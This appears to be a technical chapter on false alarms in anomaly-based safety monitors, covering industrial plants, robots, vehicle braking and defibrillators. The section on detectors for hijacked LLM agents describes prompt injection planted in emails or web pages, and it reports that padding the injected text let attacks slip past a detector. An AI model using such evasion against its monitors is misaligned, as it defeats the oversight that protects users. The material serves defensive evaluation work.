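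*Sequence Covering for Efficient Host-Based Intrusion Detection* (2017) shows the value of recording a wider range of normal behavior. Its detector compares a program's system calls with a library of normal sequences. The library started with 833 sequences, and the researchers then added the 1,000 remaining normal sequences that least resembled them. The detector's AUROC, the chance that an attack scores as more abnormal than a normal sequence, rose from 0.84 or 0.88, depending on the version, to 0.96 or 0.99. Part of this gain probably comes from an easier test, because the normal sequences that were hardest to recognize were moved out of the test and into the library.

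In safety-critical software, engineers can use tests to record a wider range of normal behaviour. In *Thread Homeostasis*, Alsharnouby and Somayaji (2019) propose learning a self-driving platform's normal behaviour during its verification tests and then freezing the baseline. Such tests are designed to reach states that seldom occur in ordinary operation. The approach still relies on the tests covering valid operation, and Alsharnouby and Somayaji acknowledge that nobody can test every input.

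Some methods deliberately tighten the boundary around normal data. *TPA-AD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates artificial anomalies just outside the recorded range of a train's axle bearings and trains a model to separate them from normal readings. If the recording covers only some speeds and loads, valid readings at other speeds may fall among the artificial anomalies and be flagged. Wang and colleagues report an average precision of 0.95 across eleven tests, but they chose each threshold using the test labels, so the figure doesn't show how many false alarms a threshold fixed in advance would raise.

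Overfitting is easier to see in baselines made of rules. A rule miner searches recordings for statements that always held, known as invariants, and the monitor raises an alarm when one fails. Some invariants reflect physics or the control program, but others held only by chance. Suppose storm water reached the pumping station three times during the recording, and chance decided which of the two pumps was on duty each time. The probability that the same pump was on duty all three times is 25%. If it was pump A, the miner would record "if storm water, then pump A", and the first storm with pump B on duty would raise a false alarm. With 20 such rare conditions, the miner would record about five accidental rules on average.

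Miners examine far more than 20 conditions. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) extracted 4,502,209 invariants from seven days of normal operation at SWaT, or about 11 for each of the 410,400 rows of data. Its miner accepted combinations that appeared in just one row, which is weak evidence for a rule about how the plant must behave. The paper gives no false-positive rate because it used the invariants to filter a list of possible attacks rather than to raise alarms.

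*Bridging Both Worlds in Semantics and Time* (2023) reports that a detector built on mined invariants caught 89 attacks, or 74%, and raised 17 false alarms, so 16% of its alarms were wrong. The mined rules also did worse than constraints taken from the plant's control logic when the researchers added random disturbances to normal operation. The paper promotes a rival method, but its explanation is reasonable. A control program is written for a task, so behavior that departs from it is more likely to matter than behavior that departs from a coincidental pattern in the training data.

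One way to remove accidental rules is to try to break them. *Adversarial Specification Mining* (2021) mines a description of how a software component behaves, generates tests meant to contradict it, then mines again with the counterexamples included. The equivalent at the pumping station would be to run pump B during a storm and see whether anything goes wrong. Engineers can run such tests on software with little effort, but for machinery they may have to wait for the right conditions, such as a storm.

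### Inputs that training never reached

In a neural network, overfitting can also leave parts of the model untrained. Suppose the station's recordings contain no flush and the second pump's motor current is always zero. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the weights on that current keep roughly their random starting values. When the second pump starts, the network multiplies a nonzero current by these weights, and its predictions for every other sensor may shift.

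The best measurements of this effect come from research on AI agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls after it has finished, looking for signs that it followed instructions an attacker had planted in an email, web page or other text. Most of these detectors were trained on labelled attacks as well as harmless runs, so they are not strictly anomaly-based monitors.

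The study used two benchmarks. AgentDrift, introduced by Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), contains 12,536 artificial runs in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. Of these, 5,536 are successful attacks, 1,500 are attacks that the agent resisted, and 5,500 contain no attack. AgentDojo provided recorded runs of five commercial language models, 2,294 of them hijacked and 392 without an attack.

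Abbasi and colleagues set each trained detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in its training data, and never adjusted it on test data. The simplest detector uses ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' replies. A second, combined detector also counts how often the agent called each tool. A third uses a GRU, a small neural network that reads the tool calls in order. Even on test runs similar to its training data, the GRU caught only 68% of attacks instead of 80%, so its training scores had been too optimistic.

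The researchers then hid the names of a growing share of the tools, so the detectors treated those tools as new. Tool coverage is the share of test tool calls that use a tool that appeared in training.

| Detector | AUROC, full coverage | AUROC, zero coverage | False-positive rate, full coverage | False-positive rate, zero coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
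| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| GRU | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| GRU with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

With full coverage, the GRU performed best, followed by the combined detector and then the behaviour-only detector. The rankings crossed near 50% coverage and reversed below it. At 48%, the combined detector had already lost its advantage over the behaviour-only one. A security team that chose the detector with the best test score would have chosen the one that performed worst once its agents got new tools.

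The reason is that the GRU represents every unfamiliar tool with the same "unknown" marker, which never occurred in training. When Abbasi and colleagues withheld a whole domain and its tools, this marker helped make harmless runs score much more like attacks. The combined detector has a milder version of the problem. A run with only unfamiliar tools has a count of zero for every known tool, which no training run had. These zeros alone multiplied the detector's estimated odds of an attack by five to seven. Tool counts raised the odds that much in only 11% to 15% of training runs.

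Dropout fixed most of the problem. Randomly replacing 20% of the tool names with the unknown marker during training taught the GRU to work without them and did not reduce its accuracy on familiar tools. A similar change to the combined detector made it perform about as well on withheld domains as the detector that used behaviour alone.

Dropout does not handle every kind of change. Another detector in the study uses a language model to convert the text of each step into numbers, so new tool names do not activate untrained inputs. Its false-positive rate still rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three withheld domains, and in the other two it caught only 35% and 62% of attacks. The reversal, in which the combined detector does worse than the behaviour-only one, may also depend on the data. It did not appear consistently when Abbasi and colleagues withheld groups of tasks within AgentDojo.

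### Learning the benchmark instead of the behaviour

Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. At its original threshold, the combined detector flagged 22.4% of the harmless runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. The same designs reached AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so it was possible to learn to detect the hijacked runs.

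The detectors had apparently learned how each benchmark was made. In AgentDrift, the word "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training runs but only 5% of attacked ones. Attacked runs also tended to contain short tool replies. When Abbasi and colleagues padded the planted text with 1,200 characters, the combined detector caught only 3% of attacks, down from 77%. Accidental patterns like these can therefore cause missed attacks as well as false positives.

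AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, was not trained on either benchmark. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, but with an open model it still flagged 17% of the harmless runs. Judging an action's purpose seems to transfer better than recognising familiar patterns, although the monitor's developers had also evaluated it on AgentDojo, which may have helped its score.

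AgentDrift includes 1,500 harmless runs whose legitimate content resembles an attack. In the test data, the combined detector flagged 38.7% of these but only 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs, even though both kinds were labelled harmless in its training data. If 2% of runs were attacks, 11.7% of the detector's alarms would be correct when all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks.

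Only some of this applies to a baseline trained on normal data alone. Such a baseline has no labelled attacks to learn a misleading clue from, and it would flag a suspicious-looking run only if the run were also unusual, so the 38.7% is not an estimate for anomaly-based monitors. The problem with thresholds taken from training scores still applies. So does the problem with untrained inputs, because it depends on what the training data left out, whether or not the data contained attacks. It is less clear how well dropout would work, since a baseline that learns to ignore missing or unfamiliar inputs may also ignore a real fault that shows up in them.

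### Baselines that accept too much

Loosening a baseline reduces false positives but can also make the monitor miss hazards. Cheng and colleagues warn that a monitor that accepts too many patterns will never raise a warning. In the study of vehicle monitors, some had no false positives but hardly raised any warnings.

Autoencoders can become too permissive. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) explains that they sometimes rebuild inputs well even when the training data contained nothing similar, which gives anomalies low scores. In *Reconstruction Error-based Anomaly Detection with Few Outlying Examples* (2023), ordinary autoencoders trained for 2,500 passes over the training data eventually learned to rebuild the anomalies too. Longer training can therefore make a baseline too tight for new valid data or too loose for faults, and the training error falls in both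 cases. The outcome depends on the model. In *GT-PSSM* (2026), which checked its detector every five passes, a closer fit to the training data went together with better detection.

Faults in the training data can also make a baseline too permissive. The previous section's ceiling on the distance score of a recorded regime applies to a recorded fault as well. If a jammed pump fills more than about 3.8% of the recording, its score cannot rise above 5, so a threshold of 5 never catches it. If the recording had no faults, the same jam would score 40. Adding jams to the recording therefore makes the monitor accept them, just as it does with flushes.

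In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on SWaT after mixing attack readings into the normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of its original size. Detectors that compare a reading with its nearest neighbours lost the most performance, probably because one attack in the training data gives every similar attack a close neighbour. Isolation forests and detectors based on principal components, histograms or support vector machines stayed relatively stable. A detector's performance after clean training did not predict how much contamination would affect it.

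Adding random noise to normal readings did much less harm than inserting attacks, although Ozbek and colleagues tried only one strength of noise. They also set every threshold on separate, correctly labelled data. Plant operators who overlook an attack in their training data may well overlook one in their calibration data too, which would raise the threshold.

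## How a threshold turns scores into alarms

Engineers usually choose a monitor's threshold based on the false-positive rate they are willing to accept. They score a calibration set of recordings of valid operation and set the threshold so that only that share of the scores lies above it. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores. The calibration set excludes recordings used to fit the baseline, because their scores can be artificially low if the baseline is overfitted.

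For a system that works in separate runs, such as a robot that folds towels, a limit on the false-alarm rate per reading can be misleading. If a run has 300 readings and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 95% of valid runs will contain at least one. When an alarm stops the robot, engineers need to limit the share of valid runs that contain any alarm.

### Conformal thresholds

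Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting such limits, works in three steps:

1. Record n valid runs and note the highest anomaly score in each.
2. Sort these n maximum scores from smallest to largest.
3. Use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(1 − a)(n + 1)⌉, a is the budget and the brackets mean rounding up.

A new valid run then exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most a. To see why, add the new run's maximum to the other n. If the new run is no different in kind, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top n + 1 − k places, so the probability is

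(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ a

With 50 calibration runs and a budget of 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest maximum, and a new valid run exceeds it 5 times in 51, or 9.8% of the time. With 10 runs, the threshold is the largest maximum, and the rate is 1 in 11. The ordinary 90th percentile of 10 runs is the ninth smallest maximum, which a new valid run exceeds 2 times in 11, or 18% of the time. The "+ 1" in the formula corrects for this excess over the budget. With 10 runs and a budget of 5%, k is 11, so no finite threshold can guarantee the budget.

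The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, but it does require the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the new run were shuffled in with the calibration runs, the scores would not show which one was new. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, point out that readings within a run are not exchangeable, because each resembles the one before. Using one number per run avoids this problem, because then only whole runs have to be exchangeable.

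Even whole runs stop being exchangeable when conditions change. Ward and colleagues list new surroundings, different operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors as possible causes. If a pumping station's monitor is calibrated in a dry summer, its guarantee doesn't extend to a wet autumn. Such a mismatch may also partly explain why a nominal 1% rate became about 80% on the SWaT water-treatment testbed.

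A monitor can represent a run by the sum of its scores instead of the maximum. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor for robots that repeatedly plan several movements, carry out the first few and plan again. Successive plans overlap in time, and the monitor adds up how much the overlapping parts disagree. Because this sum never decreases, its final value is also its highest, so a threshold set on the final values of successful runs limits false alarms over a whole run.

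*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) found, however, that a running sum recognises failed runs mainly because they last longer. A valid run that takes unusually long would probably raise an alarm for the same reason.

### Measured rates on robots

Conformal thresholds suit robots because successful runs are easy to collect, while staging failures can damage the robot or its surroundings. Ward and colleagues studied a two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to plug in cables in a data centre. Their monitor predicts what the gripper cameras will show next and uses the uncertainty of that prediction as its score. Römer and colleagues combined two scores on five tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope. One score measures how unfamiliar the camera view is, and the other measures how widely the control network's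 candidate movements vary. Their monitor raises an alarm only when both are high.

The table shows the share of successful runs that raised an alarm and the share of failed runs that the monitor caught.

| Monitor and threshold | Calibration runs | Budget | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues, fixed | 7 | 15% | 12% | 95% |
| Römer and colleagues, fixed | 50 simulated or 10 real | 1–10% | 13% | 59% |
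| Same monitor, band | 50 simulated or 10 real | 1–10% | 16% | 72% |
| Same monitor, separate threshold at each moment | 50 simulated or 10 real | 1–10%, without a guarantee | 35% | 91% |

Ward and colleagues' 12% rate is close to the 12.5% that the formula gives for seven runs. But the agreement is weak evidence, because each test used only seven valid runs and the rate had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points over 32 random splits of the data. In their recordings, the score also tended to rise when the robot tried to grab a cable, because such attempts, though valid, were rare in the training data.

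Römer and colleagues averaged their results over false-alarm budgets from 1% to 10%, so a monitor that met every budget would have had an average false-alarm rate of at most about 5.5%. The fixed threshold and the band, which follows the score's usual course during a run, both far exceeded this. One likely reason is that the researchers trained part of the monitor on the same runs they used for calibration, which violates a condition of the guarantee, although they report that this worked well in practice. Another likely reason is that they deliberately altered some test scenes, for example by changing the size of the blocks.

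The last threshold in the table is a separate percentile for each moment of the run. It limits the share of valid runs flagged at any one moment, but the share flagged at some point during the run can be higher. Römer and colleagues still used it for their main results because it caught far more failures, and caught them earlier.

It is also easy to compare a budget with the wrong rate. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) tracked the objects on a robot's table and compared their movements with demonstrations. A 5% budget led to alarms on 0.2% to 3% of valid time steps, and a 99% budget led to alarms on only 10% to 15%. They conclude that the nominal level does not match the measured one. However, their budget applies to whole runs. A run that briefly crosses the threshold counts in full against the budget but adds only a few flagged steps, so the two sets of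 figures may be compatible. The threshold also omits the "+ 1" correction, so the budget is only approximate.

### Unfamiliar tasks and settings

The guarantee no longer applies when a robot meets something new, which is when it matters most. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of at most 5% on robots that folded a red towel or wiped up a spill. They then gave the folding robot a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, and gave the wiping robot a green towel, although it had trained only with white and grey ones. The robots still succeeded in roughly half to three quarters of these runs, but with the original thresholds, some of the monitors flagged most or nearly all of the successful runs.

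Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes should perhaps count as failures, because the robot moved slowly or jerkily. If so, some of the alarms were correct. Thresholds from the familiar setting did work well in simulation, where the change was a 10-centimetre shift in the camera's position, so the size and kind of change matter.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on robots that follow written instructions, with budgets of 15% to 25%. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance, with examples of failures added to its training data. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it left alone. On a robot model called OpenVLA, this fell from 67.0% on familiar tasks to 51.3% on tasks withheld from training, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

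Balanced accuracy combines false alarms and missed failures into one number, but the results for a second robot model, π0, allow a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. Park and colleagues also report an accuracy that weights successes and failures by how often they occur. Between familiar and new tasks, this accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.0%, while balanced accuracy fell from 78.8% to 63.4%. The robot succeeded in 84% of runs overall. If it also succeeded in most runs on the new tasks, these figures imply that the detector flagged at most about 16% of successful runs on familiar tasks and at least about 49% on new ones.

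### What an average rate hides

A monitor can meet its budget and still raise an alarm every time the system enters a particular regime. Suppose the pumping station's baseline comes from steady running, and its calibration set is a full month that includes a flush. The flush readings make up 0.5% of the month and have the highest scores, around 20. With a budget of 1%, the threshold has to leave 1% of the readings above it. The flush takes up half of this allowance, and the most extreme 0.5% of steady readings take up the rest:

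0.5% × 100% + 99.5% × 0.5% ≈ 1.0%

If the noise in steady running follows a bell curve, the threshold ends up at about 2.8. The monitor then meets its false-alarm budget exactly, but no flush can finish. Adding the flush to the calibration set did not help, because a percentile threshold is set below the highest scores, and rare regimes tend to have those scores. A conformal threshold for whole days has the same problem, because flush days are 1 in 30, or 3.3% of all days, and a 5% budget allows an alarm on every one of them.

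Tightening the budget to 0.1% is not a good solution either. The threshold rises to about 20.8, but a fifth of the flush readings still exceed it, so every flush sets off an alarm within seconds. The monitor also misses a blockage that cuts the flow from 40 to 25 litres per second, because the blockage has a score of about 15.

Engineers can instead set a separate threshold for each regime, each with its own guarantee. Xu and colleagues found that this helped on their real robots when they calibrated with successful runs from each setting. But the monitor has to detect which regime the system is in, and each regime needs its own calibration data. The formula requires at least 19 runs for a 5% budget, which takes 19 months at one flush a month. A 1% budget requires at least 99 flushes, which takes more than eight years.

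A separate threshold is also of little use if the score still comes from the wrong baseline. If one of the two pumps jams during a flush, the flow drops back to about 40 litres per second. The steady-running baseline then gives a score near 0, so the jam looks normal. The monitor also needs a separate baseline for flushes, so that it compares each flush with other flushes.

### From rates to workload and precision

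A low false-positive rate can still produce many alarms. At one reading per second, a rate of 0.1% produces about 86 false alarms a day, and 1% produces 864. If the station's operators can investigate five a day, the rate has to stay below about 0.006%. These figures count each flagged reading separately, so the number of incidents is smaller when flagged readings cluster.

Precision also depends on how common hazards are. If h is the share of time windows that contain a hazard, d the share of hazards that the monitor detects and f the false-positive rate, then

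precision = h·d / (h·d + (1 − h)·f)

Suppose one window in 10,000 contains a hazard, and the monitor detects 95% of hazards with a false-positive rate of 1%. In 10,000 windows, it raises on average 0.95 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so its precision is 0.94%. Detecting every hazard would raise precision only to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would instead raise it to about 49%. The effect also matters when hazards are less rare. The agent detectors in the previous section had low precision even with attacks in 2% of runs.

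The workload a monitor creates can therefore be a better basis for comparison than detection alone. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated attacks on a large computer network and ranked detectors by the share they found within a budget of ten false positives a day. One simple detector, which matches events against known bad patterns, found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day. Even with a budget of 100 a day, it found only 1%.

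### Waiting for several abnormal windows

A common way to reduce false alarms is a persistence rule, which raises an alarm only after several abnormal windows in a row. If noise makes each window abnormal with an independent probability of 1 in 100, three in a row have a probability of

0.01³ = 1 in a million

At one window per second, requiring three abnormal windows in a row cuts false alarms from 864 a day to about one every 12 days. The benefit is smaller if the noise lasts more than one window. If each abnormal window has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the probability of three in a row is 1 in 400.

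Römer and colleagues compared scores from a single moment with scores summed over a sliding window of recent moments. Single-moment scoring flagged most of the successful runs. The sliding window raised far fewer false alarms and delayed detection only slightly, so summing scores over time can be very effective against brief disturbances.

A flush produces 12,960 abnormal readings in a row, so requiring three in a row before raising an alarm only delays the alarm by two seconds. Requiring four hours of abnormal readings would let the flush finish, but it would also leave a jammed pump running for that long.

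More sophisticated ways of accumulating evidence have the same limitation. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, describe a test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. An ordinary threshold cannot do this, since even a one-in-a-million event eventually happens. The test checks whether a system still behaves as a mathematical model predicts. It keeps a running total that starts at 1 and updates it after each observation:

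new total = old total × (1 + stake × score)

The score is never below −1, and its average is zero or less as long as the prediction holds. Before each observation, the monitor sets the stake to a number between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of a false alarm. Ville's inequality guarantees that the total reaches this level with a probability of at most δ while the prediction holds.

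In one example, a robot climbing a hill is expected to slip back on a quarter of its steps. A slip scores 0.75 and a forward step scores −0.25. With a stake of 0.4, each slip multiplies the total by 1.3 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.9. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 1%, the monitor raises an alarm only when the total reaches 100. That would take 18 slips in a row or a longer period with too many slips.

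This guarantee is strong, but it depends on the prediction being right for every valid state. If the prediction at the pumping station described only steady running, a flush would violate it for hours, and the total would rise until the monitor raised a false alarm.

### Votes and combined signals

Another approach is to require several monitors to agree. If three monitors each have an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a two-out-of-three vote reduces the rate to about 0.03%. But monitors trained on the same recordings do not make independent mistakes. If the recordings contain no flush, a distance score, a density score and a forecasting error will probably all be high during a flush, so the vote will still produce a false alarm.

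*Closing the Loop* (Korkmaz, Bicakci and Uzunay, 2026) describes a monitor for internet-connected devices that combines three scores, based on clusters of normal traffic, traffic volume and the protocols in use. All three scores come from the same harmless traffic, which the researchers generated from seven kinds of request. A legitimate device that started making an eighth kind could look unusual on several scores at once. If that raised an alarm, the system would automatically disconnect the device.

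Votes help more when the monitors measure different things. Römer and colleagues' two scores do, because a scene can be unfamiliar to a robot even when its next action is clear. With the fixed threshold, raising an alarm when either score was high flagged 57% of successful runs. Requiring both to be high reduced this to 13%, but also reduced the share of failures caught from 93% to 59%.

Canale tested a more gradual way to combine signals. The simulated network had 200 people, 343 devices and 23 services, and each unusual event, such as a login from a new device, added to a risk score for the person or system involved. If r is the current risk and w the weight of the new signal, the update is

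r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each raise the risk from 0 to 0.75, above the alarm threshold of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours if no new signals arrive.

The results depended heavily on the weights. The plain version divides a signal's strength by 1 + log(1 + f), where f is the number of times its rule fires per day. The stronger version, rarity weighting, divides it by 1 + f/10. If a rule fires 1,000 times a day, its signal keeps about an eighth of its strength in the plain version and about a hundredth under rarity weighting.

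| Method | False positives a day | Attacks found | Attacks found within 10 false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour baselines alone | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Plain fusion | 290 | 62% | 10% |
| Rarity-weighted fusion | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Rarity-weighted fusion with tuned rules | 11 | 63% | 63% |

Plain fusion barely reduced false alarms, while rarity weighting cut them by about 90% without missing more attacks. The tuned rules also ignore alerts that harmless activity triggered during a warm-up period. However, the share of attacks found fell by two thirds on types that Canale added after the tuning. The simulation also recorded every layer of the network, which real organisations rarely manage. On a set of real login records, Canale's methods found the attackers within the budget only once.

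Rarity weighting works because most false alarms in the simulation came from rules that fired constantly. A monthly flush is rare, so if the monitor counts each flush as one firing, f is about 0.03 and the signal keeps almost all of its strength. The flow, the head and both motor currents also change together, but the formula treats them as four separate pieces of evidence. With a weight of only 0.3 each, they raise the risk to 0.76 and set off the alarm.

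## What happens when the monitor intervenes in a valid state

The harm from a false positive depends on what the monitor does and on what surrounds the system at that moment. If the pumping station's monitor only writes to a log, a false positive during the flush takes up a few minutes of the operators' time, but if it can shut down the pumps, the false positive ends the flush. If a monitor makes a truck brake suddenly, a car close behind may hit the truck.

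Most of the well-documented cases involve monitors with hand-set rules, or monitors whose makers have not disclosed how they work. These cases show the effects a false intervention can have, whatever its cause, but not how often an anomaly-based monitor would make one.

### Lost service

Monitors can reject many correct outputs along with the wrong ones. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to find the runway in images taken during an aircraft's landing approach, then added three monitors. The first is rule-based and checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within fixed limits. The other two are learned. One flags images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or edge content compared with the training images, and the other compares the network's internal values with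 those recorded during correct detections. Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images that the network got wrong, but also about 30% of those it got right.

If the monitor rejects only an occasional image, the aircraft can use the next one a moment later and continue its approach. But if the monitor reacts to something that lasts for the whole approach, such as an unusual runway surface, it may reject every image, and the crew would have to land without the system or go around.

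At the pumping station, lost service eventually becomes a hazard. Suppose the discharge pipe blocks once a year with monthly flushing and six times a year without it. A monitor that ends every flush causes five extra blockages a year. If it also detects all six, its detection rate is perfect, and its precision rises because the extra blockages add true alarms.

### Braking for an obstacle that is not there

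Automatic emergency braking is meant to stop a vehicle before it hits something. In 2023, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Daimler trucks after 18 drivers complained that their trucks had braked with no obstacle ahead. According to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2023), the braking ranged from brief and partial to a complete stop in the travel lane.

The regulator widened the investigation two years later. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers an estimated 250,000 trucks and 347 reports that may relate to the defect. Of these, 24 involve a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. Daimler replied that the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by 5 miles per hour. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the investigation was still active in November 2026. NHTSA does not specify whether the trucks' detectors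 are learned or rule-based. It describes the fault as mistaking something for an obstacle. This differs from reacting to an unusual scene, but the driver behind faces the same danger.

The size of the danger depends on how long the braking lasts. If two vehicles travel at the same speed v and the one in front brakes to a standstill, the one behind needs a gap of at least

v·t + (v² / 2)·(1/b − 1/a)

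where t is the second driver's reaction time, a is the first vehicle's deceleration and b is the second's, with b no greater than a. At 65 miles per hour, or 29 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and decelerations of 6 and 5 metres per second squared, the gap must be about 58 metres. That is two seconds of driving, so anyone following more closely would hit the truck. After a loss of only 5 miles per hour, the gap shrinks by about 2 metres each second, which gives the second driver much more time.

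NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Tesla cars, about 25,900 of which were the subject of reports, and it identified no collisions. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, and drivers overrode the braking with the accelerator. NHTSA closed the investigation in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. The braking came from the cars' driver-assistance features, not their emergency braking system, so it was not a safety monitor's error. Still, the case suggests that a false intervention is much less dangerous if it is mild and an attentive person can cancel it.

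US rules for new light vehicles will limit false braking. In the false-activation tests under eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a car must not add 0.25 g or more to the deceleration that manual braking would produce. Braking at 0.25 g slows a car by about 5.5 miles per hour each second, so the rule allows mild false braking. 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* lists two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover road works. In the other, it passes between two vehicles outside its path.

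The plate is a sensible choice because a Daimler truck braked hard for one in NHTSA's test. Daimler called the plate unrepresentative of real driving, although the standard describes such plates as common in road construction. But the two tests cover very little of valid driving. Truck drivers told regulators that shadows from overpasses and guardrails on curves had set off their brakes, according to Land Line, and many of the Tesla complaints also mentioned shadows. The standard's test conditions exclude overhead structures, rain and driving towards a low sun, so a car can pass both tests and still brake for a shadow under a bridge.

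NHTSA's automatic emergency braking standard is due to apply from September 2029. In November 2026, the agency proposed delaying it to September 2031 because current systems struggle at high speeds and in low light (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026).

### Shocks that the heart did not need

The best evidence that false interventions can kill comes from implanted defibrillators. These devices monitor the heart and treat dangerously fast rhythms in the ventricles, its main pumping chambers, with a shock or a burst of rapid pacing. Doctors call this therapy inappropriate if the patient has no such rhythm.

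Implantable defibrillators detect dangerous heart rhythms mostly by rules, and a doctor sets the heart rate at which the device should act. Some devices also have a small learned baseline, a stored template of the patient's own heartbeat, and compare the electrical shape of new beats with it. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes a patient whose device gave a shock during atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers. The doctor had set a low limit, equivalent to about 162 beats a minute, because the patient had previously had a dangerous rhythm at that rate. All three checks wrongly supported a shock, because the heart rate exceeded the limit, the timing check pointed to a ventricular rhythm, and eight beats matched the template by less than 70% on average.

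An implanted defibrillator should not shock a patient for either atrial fibrillation or a fast heartbeat during exercise, although atrial fibrillation is a disorder and so not a valid operating state in the same sense. According to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*, atrial fibrillation and other fast rhythms that start above the ventricles caused more than 80% of the inappropriate shocks in the MADIT II trial. Patients who received such shocks had twice the risk of death. A shock can weaken the heart muscle or start a new arrhythmia, but sicker patients may also be more likely both to receive shocks and to die.

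A randomised trial largely avoids that problem. MADIT-RIT, which Arthur Moss and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings and followed them for 1.4 years on average. The percentages compare each group's rate with the conventional group's.

| Setting | When the device acted | First inappropriate therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
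| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more | – | – |
| High-rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 79% lower | 55% lower |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 76% lower | 44% lower, not statistically significant |

The trial suggested that fast treatment at low rates is not necessary to prevent sudden death, contrary to what doctors had long assumed. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* notes that patients with the higher limits did not faint significantly more often. The high-rate setting amounts to a higher threshold, and the delayed setting to a persistence rule. Waiting works here because many fast rhythms, including some from the ventricles, end by themselves within a minute. That reason does not apply to the pumping station's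 flush.

The trial tested the whole policy of intervening early, and patients did worse under it. This does not prove that inappropriate shocks caused the extra deaths. Inappropriate therapy includes pacing as well as shocks, and the new settings also reduced treatment of real ventricular rhythms that would have ended on their own, which may explain some of the benefit.

Current practice follows these results. *Optimal Strategies* recommends either of the trial's new settings or those of a similar trial, ADVANCE III. *Temporal trends in the primary prevention of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator selection* describes higher limits and longer delays as part of contemporary programming. According to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, 7% of patients now receive an inappropriate shock over four years.

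Some doctors have set the threshold even higher. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices acted only above 220 beats a minute. About 2% of patients a year received inappropriate therapy, and no deaths were attributed to the setting. The registry had no randomised comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than MADIT-RIT.

### Many units stopping at once

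A false intervention that is harmless in one vehicle can block traffic across a city if hundreds of vehicles make it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so they were still in a valid operating state. However, the cars sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for a reply.

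Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026), a filing to the company's California regulator, reports that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had little trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended the service.

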